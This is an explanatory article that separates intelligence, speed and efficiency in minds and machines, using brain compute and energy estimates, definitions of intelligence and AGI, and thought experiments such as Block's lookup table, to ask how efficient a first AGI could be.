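# Intelligence, speed and efficiency as separate properties of a mind, and how efficient a first AGI could be

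## The terms and units used to compare minds and machines

Intelligence, speed and efficiency are separate properties of anything that thinks, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. A system's intelligence is the range of problems it can solve or learn to solve. Speed is the clock time that a given piece of thinking takes. Efficiency is the performance a system gets from each unit of some resource, such as energy or money. Researchers compare human brains with artificial intelligence (AI) on all three, usually while arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Part of that argument is over whether the first AGI could be far more efficient than the human brain or would be wasteful, as early designs often are. The answer depends on which resource and which AGI the speaker means.

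### Two systems with the same answers

Suppose two systems answer every question on the same exam correctly. One is a data centre that takes a second per question, and the other takes an hour per question but runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. On this evidence, neither is more intelligent, and only harder or more unusual questions could show a difference in intelligence. The data centre is 3,600 times faster, but which system is more efficient depends on the resource being measured, such as energy or time.

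A human brain that spends an hour on a question at 20 watts uses 72,000 joules. A data centre that answers it in one second while drawing 50 megawatts (an invented but realistic figure) uses 50 million joules, roughly 700 times as much. If the data centre answers a thousand different questions in that same second, each answer takes 50,000 joules, and the data centre is more energy-efficient than the brain. Its intelligence and the wait for any single answer have not changed. Engineers call that wait latency and the number of answers per unit of time throughput. A system can have poor latency and excellent throughput, or the reverse.

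Published results for real systems already report ability and speed separately. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on it at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra improved on both measures, but a model could improve on one without the other. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first took up the term AGI, told the journalist George Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself and is just faster, as reported in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

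### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules. A 20-watt brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, which measures speed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power in these units. It gives two machines of the time for reference. The V100 graphics processor performed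 about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a one followed by fourteen zeros) and cost about $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. People often compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100.

A computer can match the brain in FLOP/s and still be unable to run a brain-sized network, because it also needs enough memory to hold the network's numbers and enough memory bandwidth (measured in bytes per second) to bring them to the processor in time. When the numbers arrive late, the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step. The essay *Brain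 Efficiency* estimates that one graphics processor (GPU) from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about a thousand GPUs, which together could run about a thousand copies of it at once.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, loosely comparable to the strength of one synapse. A token is the piece of text that a language model reads or writes in one step, often a short word or part of a longer one. In the standard design, processing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter in use, one to multiply and one to add, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

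Training is the computation that sets the parameters, and inference is the computation that uses them afterwards. Training can take far more computation than a single inference. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. It would have to label about a billion pictures to use as much computation as its training did. Anyone who compares an AI with a person therefore has to specify whether they are counting the AI's training, and whether they are counting the person's education.

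### The brain in numbers

Most papers give 86 billion as the number of neurons in the human brain. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, shows that four brains are too few to establish a precise average. The sample mean was 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For four data points, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, which puts the true average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age, brain weight or laboratory practice may explain the gap, but nobody has shown which. Still, the highest bound is only 1.6 times the lowest, and other uncertainties in comparing brains with computers are much larger.

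Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, are one unit used to compare minds and machines. Neuroscientists estimate that a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average and that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death.

Average firing rates are even less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power took 10 or even 100 as the average. Carlsmith thinks 100 is too high, mainly because of the energy it would require. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 impulses per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may also overstate the average, since researchers tend to record from active cells and overlook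 silent ones. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 impulse per second. Multiplying that by the number of synapses gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, where a synaptic event is one impulse arriving at one synapse. Researchers also disagree about how many FLOP each event is worth, though Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match what the brain does.

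The brain's power consumption is better known than its synapse count or firing rate, though sources still differ by a factor of up to 2.5. *Brain Efficiency* gives about 10 watts, while the review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25. A rough calculation supports the higher range. *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach* puts the brain's share of the body's energy at about 20%. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses just under 100 watts, so their brain would use about 19.

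### Four things "more efficient than the brain" can mean

The phrase needs a resource, and people who use it usually have one of four in mind: energy, computation, data or money.

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain does about as much arithmetic as a GPU but uses 10 watts, compared with roughly 300 for the GPU. That makes the brain about 30 times as energy-efficient, or about 15 times if it uses 20 watts. Both ratios depend on the accuracy of the estimate of the brain's arithmetic.

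Computational efficiency means using fewer FLOP to get the same result, regardless of how much electricity they use. A better chip can do the same FLOP with less power, while a better algorithm reduces the number of FLOP needed on any chip. Ordinary neural networks waste some FLOP multiplying by zero. In his estimate of the computation the brain needs, Carlsmith counts no FLOP for a synapse that receives no impulse, and he regards the waste in artificial networks as an engineering problem that new hardware can reduce.

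Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that people are more data-efficient than machines. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers with billions of hours of driving data still lack a car that drives itself everywhere. A reader fairly replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Prior experience complicates comparisons that favor machines too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers. Astra needed less practice on the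 new games, but it had already taken in far more text than any person could read, so which learner was more data-efficient depends on how much of their earlier experience is counted.

Cost has to be measured separately from energy, because electricity is cheap compared with human labor. A machine that draws 1,000 watts uses fifty times the power of a brain, yet at ten cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs ten cents an hour. Even with the price of the chips included, such a machine could cost less than a person while using far more energy. Cost doesn't track computation closely either. On Carlsmith's figures, the V100 delivered about 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku, although Fugaku's budget also paid for six years of development.

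### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, and some include speed or cost. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definitions and finds that the same system can count as AGI under some but not others. The most detailed attempt at a measurable definition is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which scores a model on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

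| Definition | What the system has to do | Place of speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Speed is one of the ten abilities; energy and money are absent |
| OpenAI's Charter, quoted by Business Standard | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | None stated |
| Expert survey, cited by Aguilera Briones | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Money is a condition |
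| François Chollet, cited by Aguilera Briones | Acquire skill efficiently on new tasks | Efficiency of learning is the thing measured |

Under the first definition, a machine that could solve any problem, but only very slowly, could score at most about 90%. Under the survey's definition, an AI that did everything a person can do at ten times the price would not qualify, so the survey's median date of 2047 is a forecast about cost as well as ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks more effectively and more affordably than people. Separating the terms is clearer, because a definition of AGI that includes low cost already partly answers the question of how expensive the first AGI will be.

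Many writers simply say "human-level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that this phrase doesn't set a fixed budget of resources for comparing performance. The machine could get an hour or a month, and one processor or a hundred thousand.

People disagree about whether any system of 2026 qualifies as AGI. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models,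 which were barely articulate but already general.

The test results do not settle whether Astra is an AGI. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for all companies' models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

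### First, mature and best possible

The question "How efficient could AGI be?" is also ambiguous because "AGI" could mean any of three systems. The first AGI is the earliest system that meets whatever definition is in use. A mature AGI has the same ability, but engineers have worked for years to reduce the energy or computation it uses. The best physically possible AGI would do the same work with the least energy or computation that the laws of physics allow, whether or not anyone ever learns how to build it.

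Carlsmith compares the brain to an old brick bridge. Someone planning a new bridge across the same river counts the old one's bricks to estimate how many they will need, and finds 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how much lower the minimum might be. Similarly, the brain supports human thought on about 20 watts, so the best possible AGI, if it may use any physical design, needs no more than that for the same work.

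The first AGI, however, has to be something that people can find. Carlsmith uses the term "findability constraints" for limits on what training processes and engineering efforts can produce. By analogy, the first person to build a bridge might need a million bricks, and later builders would study that bridge to work out which bricks it could do without.

Arguments about physical limits are relevant to the best possible AGI but only loosely to the first. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could keep improving by about that much after machines matched the brain. That would show how much engineers could still improve an AGI, but the first one could use a thousand times more energy than a brain. To conclude that the first AGI would be efficient, one would also have to show that engineers would find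 an efficient design before a wasteful one that worked.

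## Why intelligence, speed and efficiency can come apart

A wasteful first AGI is possible only if a system can be both highly intelligent and highly inefficient. The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence allows this, and its highest-scoring agent is one that no computer could run. Other definitions include efficient use of some resource in intelligence, so waste lowers a system's score. These definitions differ largely in which resource they count.

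### Legg and Hutter's measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards. They then wrote the definition as a formula:

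Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent is π, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is its intelligence. E contains every environment, such as chess or a maze, that a computer program could describe and that gives a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it is almost always about as long as the string. In the formula, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth.

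Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting strongly affects the ranking. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which action has led to the most reward after each observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, because much of the human brain specializes in handling input from human senses.

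The formula has no term for computation, energy or clock time. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can think for as long as it needs before each action. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. On every turn, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its observations so far, weights each one by its simplicity, works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if the values of K were known, calculating the futures would take far too long. The measure itself also depends on K, and Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can therefore only approach its value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

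Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence. Several earlier definitions had included them, such as Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable fact of physics, they apply to every agent anyway and the definition doesn't need to include them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent just because they used so much computation. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

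The rat is a good example because it is naturally described as equally intelligent and more efficient. The claim that resource limits are superfluous is weaker. Physical limits apply to every real agent, and a real agent can lose a great deal by being slow. The formula leaves out this loss because its environment always waits for the agent.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not account for computational efficiency, but it does favor agents that learn from little experience, which they call "data efficient". Agents that learn slowly score lower because they miss rewards they could have collected early on.

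### The giant lookup table

AIXI gets its score through unlimited computation, but a lookup table could do very well with almost none if it had an impossible amount of memory. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a computer.

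Block's machine stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The number of possible conversations is finite because a person can type only so many sentences in an hour. A team of programmers goes through them and picks out the ones to store, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is over.

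The table is far too large to build. Block considers a rough estimate in which each sentence has 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities and an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. That is many more than there are particles in the universe, and a two-hour test would square the number. Yet if the programmers arranged the conversations as a branching tree, the machine would need hardly any arithmetic to find a reply, since each new sentence would only select the next branch. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the table as a way to use memory in place of nearly all the computation.

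Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. In his view, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Legg and Hutter disagree, and would call a machine intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

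*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) questions whether people would have to write the table. If scientists had a program that modeled a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table with the same replies. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the original, and anyone who considered the original intelligent would have no obvious reason to deny that the table is too. The table saves computation when it answers, but building it takes vastly more, because the conversion has to work out a reply for every conversation that might happen, including the overwhelming majority that never will.

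Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that because a finite table could pass the test, a skeptic can't claim that no computer program could. The skeptic has to argue either that passing isn't enough for intelligence, or that any program able to pass would need an astronomical amount of resources. Aaronson also discusses a reply other writers made to arguments like Block's. A small, fast program that passed the test could not store every answer, so it would probably contain concepts and ways of reasoning and learning. He declines to say whether this is what separates real intelligence from imitation. Even if it isn't, efficiency is useful evidence, because a compact program that handles many unfamiliar questions must be working out at least some of its answers.

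### Definitions that count a resource

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers who know a task in advance can make a system highly skilled at it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. That skill doesn't show that the system could cope with something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

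To measure the difficulty of generalizing, he compares the shortest program that performs perfectly in training with the shortest program that performs well enough in the final test. The difficulty is the amount of extra information needed to turn the first program into the second, divided by the length of the second. It ranges from 0 to 1. A task scores 0 if the shortest program from training also works in the test, because the learner has nothing new to work out.

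Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He argues that human intelligence is broad but specialized, like human physical fitness, and that researchers should measure AI on tasks that matter to people. A fair test should assume only the knowledge people are born with, which he takes to be basic ideas of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. Aguilera Briones reports the complaint that this approach can end up measuring only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects more mildly that efficient learning is clearly a manifestation of intelligence but is unlikely to be all of it.

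Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system uses information and ignores how much electricity or computation it uses. A program that saw three examples of a puzzle and then tested trillions of possible rules against them would be very data-efficient but extremely wasteful of computation. AIXI is the limiting case, since it extracts as much as possible from each observation but needs infinite computation to do so. Chollet's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's on which tasks should count, but both reward learning from little data and neither accounts for the computation used.

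*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, takes computation into account. In it, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Their example is an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before a belt carries the letter past the bins. A larger neural network might read more accurately but finish too late. The best program is the one that sorts the most mail in the time available, even if a slower program would make fewer reading errors.

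Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is a desirable property for real systems and that engineers can build programs that provably have it. They are less certain that AI as a whole is best understood as the study of bounded optimality. Bounded optimality describes how well a program uses its machine, so by itself it is a poor measure of ability. A thermostat might make perfect use of its tiny processor, while a badly written program on a supercomputer might waste most of its hardware and still be much more intelligent, solving thousands of problems that the thermostat can't.

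*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to living things and combines several resources in one number. It divides the skill a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time it uses, then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself viable. Adding these resources requires deciding how many kilowatt-hours an hour of practice is worth. Suppose one learner needs 10 hours of practice and 1 kilowatt-hour to reach a skill level that another reaches with 1 hour and 100 kilowatt-hours. If an hour counts the same as a kilowatt-hour, their totals are 11 and 101, so the slower learner is more efficient. If an hour counts as much as 100 kilowatt-hours, the totals are 1,001 and 200, so the faster learner is more efficient. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data, computation and time, so that AI systems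 differ only in how well their algorithms learn.

| Definition | What a high score requires | Resource counted |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | High reward across all computable environments | Experience, indirectly; computation is free |
| Chollet | New skills from limited knowledge and practice | Built-in knowledge and data |
| Russell and Subramanian | The best results possible on a given machine | The machine's speed and memory |
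| *A Matter of Time* | New skills while staying viable | Data, energy, development and time, added together |

### Speed, quality and the sped-up dog

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction for minds beyond the human level in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours, though the thinking would be of an ordinary human kind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

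In a 1993 essay, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that the difference between speed and intelligence matters. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. People often retell the argument using a dog that never learns to play chess, however fast it thinks.

The thought experiment of a sped-up dog is a convincing argument that speed isn't the same as intelligence. A dog whose brain ran a million times faster would react and finish each thought sooner, but it would still have a dog's memory and ways of learning. Once it had learned everything those allowed, more thinking time wouldn't help it. If its memory and learning methods also improved, the experiment would no longer be about speed alone.

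The argument is less convincing when applied to a faster human mind, because people, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions. Given enough paper and time, a person could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a chess program that plays much better than they do. A sped-up person could therefore solve problems far beyond an ordinary person's reach, if somebody had found a procedure for solving them.

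Legg and Hutter note that programmers largely reduced chess to brute-force search, examining enormous numbers of possible moves. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through speed, by examining far more positions than he could. But they add that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

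Other problems grow too quickly for speed to help. Aaronson gives the example of a computer that has to put pigeons into holes, one to a hole, with one more pigeon than holes. A person sees at once that it's impossible. Standard logic-solving programs keep trying arrangements, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such programs need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes there are 20²¹ arrangements, or about 2 × 10²⁷. A program that checked a billion of them per second would take 66 billion years, and one a million times faster would still take 66,000 years.

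People miss some patterns too. In research that Chollet cites, people found close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they did worse than a rule of thumb that goes to the farthest point each time. A mind can have the right method for one problem but lack it for another that looks almost the same, so the quality of minds, such as those of dogs and people, can't be ranked on a single scale.

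### Reaction time and intelligence test scores

Among people, speed and intelligence are somewhat correlated. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured the reaction times and general intelligence of 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simple task, participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice task, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown.

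| Age | Correlation of test score with simple reaction time | Correlation of test score with four-choice reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

The correlations are negative because people with higher scores took less time. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. At age 30, that share is about 7% for simple reaction time and 19% for four-choice reaction time. At 69, it is 10% and 28%. These relationships are substantial by the standards of psychology, but they leave most of the variation in scores unexplained. Der and Deary also warn against mixing age groups. When they pooled everyone, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58 because older people were both slower and lower-scoring.

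The intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit. People who worked quickly had time to answer more of them, so part of the correlation may come from measuring speed twice. An untimed test would better separate intelligence from speed.

Psychologists disagree about why mental speed and intelligence are related. *Binet's Error* describes an early theory, borrowed from computing, that everyone runs the same mental program but some people have faster processors. The main competing theory is that people differ in cognitive control, the ability to manage their own thinking. According to *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, other researchers emphasize working memory, although faster processing may itself help people hold more in mind.

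Mental speed may not be a single property. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* measured the shortest time people needed to see a shape to recognize it, and how quickly they could rotate a shape in their minds. Both measures correlated with scores on a reasoning test (−0.34 for recognition), but not significantly with each other.

None of these results can be applied to machines, because all the participants had human brains, with roughly the same design and the same kind of neurons. A computer, for example, can react in a thousandth of the time a person takes and still get every question on the test wrong.

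### Brain scans and the meaning of "efficiency"

According to the neural efficiency hypothesis, more intelligent people use less brain activity on the same task. It came from PET scan studies by the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues, who found that the brains of people with higher intelligence scores consumed less glucose (*EEG theta and alpha oscillations during tactical decision-making*). Haier's explanation, quoted in *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System*, was that good performers may use fewer circuits or neurons, while poor performers also activate some that don't help.

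Some later recordings of the brain's electrical activity agreed with Haier, but other studies found no such relationship or found it only under certain conditions. *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence* cites a review suggesting that the relationship appears only on easy and moderately hard tasks. On very hard tasks, able people may use more of their brain's resources than others do, possibly because they keep trying.

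*Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) tested how task difficulty affects brain activation. The researchers scanned 28 people with lower intelligence scores and 30 with higher scores as they worked on reasoning problems. The higher-scoring group got harder problems, so that both groups found the work about equally difficult. Brain activation was similar in the two groups. This suggests that much of the apparent efficiency of able people comes from finding a given task easier. With 58 participants, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

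The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack made a more basic objection in a 2015 paper, *Is "efficiency" a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?* He argued that researchers who explain lower activation by calling a brain more efficient are often just redescribing the lower activation, and that they need to say what the brain is doing differently.

Suppose two people solve the same puzzle and one shows less activation in a brain scan. She may have gone through the same mental steps in less time, which is a difference in speed. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* raises this problem for brain scans, since taking longer to respond can itself increase the signal. She may also have used a method with fewer steps, which would make her more computationally efficient. Her brain was more energy-efficient, in the sense an engineer would use for a chip, only if it went through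 the same steps in the same time using less glucose. We can't distinguish these cases from a lower signal alone, so the scans don't show that intelligent brains get more computation from each joule.

### Deadlines and extra computation

Although the three properties are separate, more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Deadlines are the clearest case. A mail-sorting program that takes three seconds to read each address, but always reads it correctly, is useless on a belt that allows two seconds and works perfectly on a belt that allows three.

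An example shows how this interacts with ability. Suppose an exam has 100 problems, 60 ordinary and 40 hard. System A makes one attempt per minute, with a 50% chance of solving an ordinary problem and no chance of solving a hard one. System B takes 20 minutes per attempt, with a 90% chance on ordinary problems and a 50% chance on hard ones. Both can retry problems until time runs out, each attempt is independent, and a checker recognizes correct answers without using any exam time. The table gives the expected number of problems each system solves.

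| Time allowed per problem | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 95 |
| 10 minutes, with both systems ten times faster | 60 | 99 |

With a ten-minute limit, B appears to have no ability because it can't finish a single attempt. In an hour it can make three attempts at each problem, which gives it a 99.9% chance of solving each ordinary problem and an 87.5% chance of solving each hard one. Making B ten times faster has a similar effect to giving it more time. System A would gain almost nothing from more time or speed, because it has already solved almost everything it can.

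A's position depends on its chance of solving a hard problem being exactly zero. If the chance were one in a thousand per attempt, it would rise to 63% over a thousand attempts. It can therefore be hard to tell a lack of speed from a lack of quality, because a system that fails a hundred times may be unable to solve the problem or may just need many more attempts.

AI developers use this effect by giving a language model more computation at inference. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose among them. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported results on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model got 74% of the problems right with one attempt each. With 64 attempts per problem, taking the most common answer, it got 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a second program to pick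 the most promising, it got 93%. The gain from 74% to 93% took about a thousand times as much computation per problem.

Extra attempts at a problem are much less useful when there is no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a piece of code, but there is no comparable check for a business plan or a diplomatic strategy. Where a check exists, a developer can reach a new level of ability by paying more for each answer, before anyone has found a cheaper way to reach it.

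## How much computation the human brain performs

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees can do the full range of human intellectual work, so it is the natural basis for estimating how much computation an AGI would need. No instrument can measure the brain's computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Published estimates run from about 10¹² FLOP/s to 10²¹ and higher. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. One counts the brain's signals, one scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and one starts from how much information the brain moves. The fourth sets an upper limit using the brain's energy use and the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information.

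Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. Ten V100 processors would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 2,500 Fugaku supercomputers. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who talked to him lean toward low figures.

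### Enough, required and equivalent

A rate of computation is enough to match the brain if, for every task the brain can do, some program running at that rate could do it too. Carlsmith defines tasks by their inputs and outputs. One example is reading about a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. A rate is required only if no lower rate would be enough. The brain is evidence that its own rate is enough, but a lower rate might be enough too.

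Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, which takes a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip multiply them. This takes orders of magnitude more work, because the laptop has to track thousands of components from moment to moment. A computer that can run the simulation is certainly powerful enough to multiply the numbers, but a less powerful computer could multiply them too.

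Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil wrote about when computers would be "equivalent" to the brain, but what counts as equivalent depends on how exact the copy has to be. Byrnes illustrates this with emulators, programs that let a PC run games written for an old console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz, about 8 times the console's clock speed, could play its games well enough, with patches for some titles and a few wrong pixels. But according to a 2011 article, a programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his emulator keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had about 1,000 times the console's clock speed.

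Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any means, to do them in a brain-like way, and to do them with a system that engineers could find. There is no reason to expect those numbers to be close. But the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least a few tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

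### The cost of one impulse

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which is based on the idea that a process inside a cell affects what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out the rest of the biology. It would have to cover how impulses cross synapses, how each neuron comes to fire or not, learning, and any other kinds of signal.

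Carlsmith estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ impulses arrive at the brain's synapses each second. An arriving impulse usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. The size of the change is the synapse's weight, so the simplest model adds the weight to the voltage, which is one FLOP. Artificial networks multiply before they add because their units send graded numbers, but an impulse either arrives or doesn't, so the model needs no multiplication. The addition can also be imprecise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

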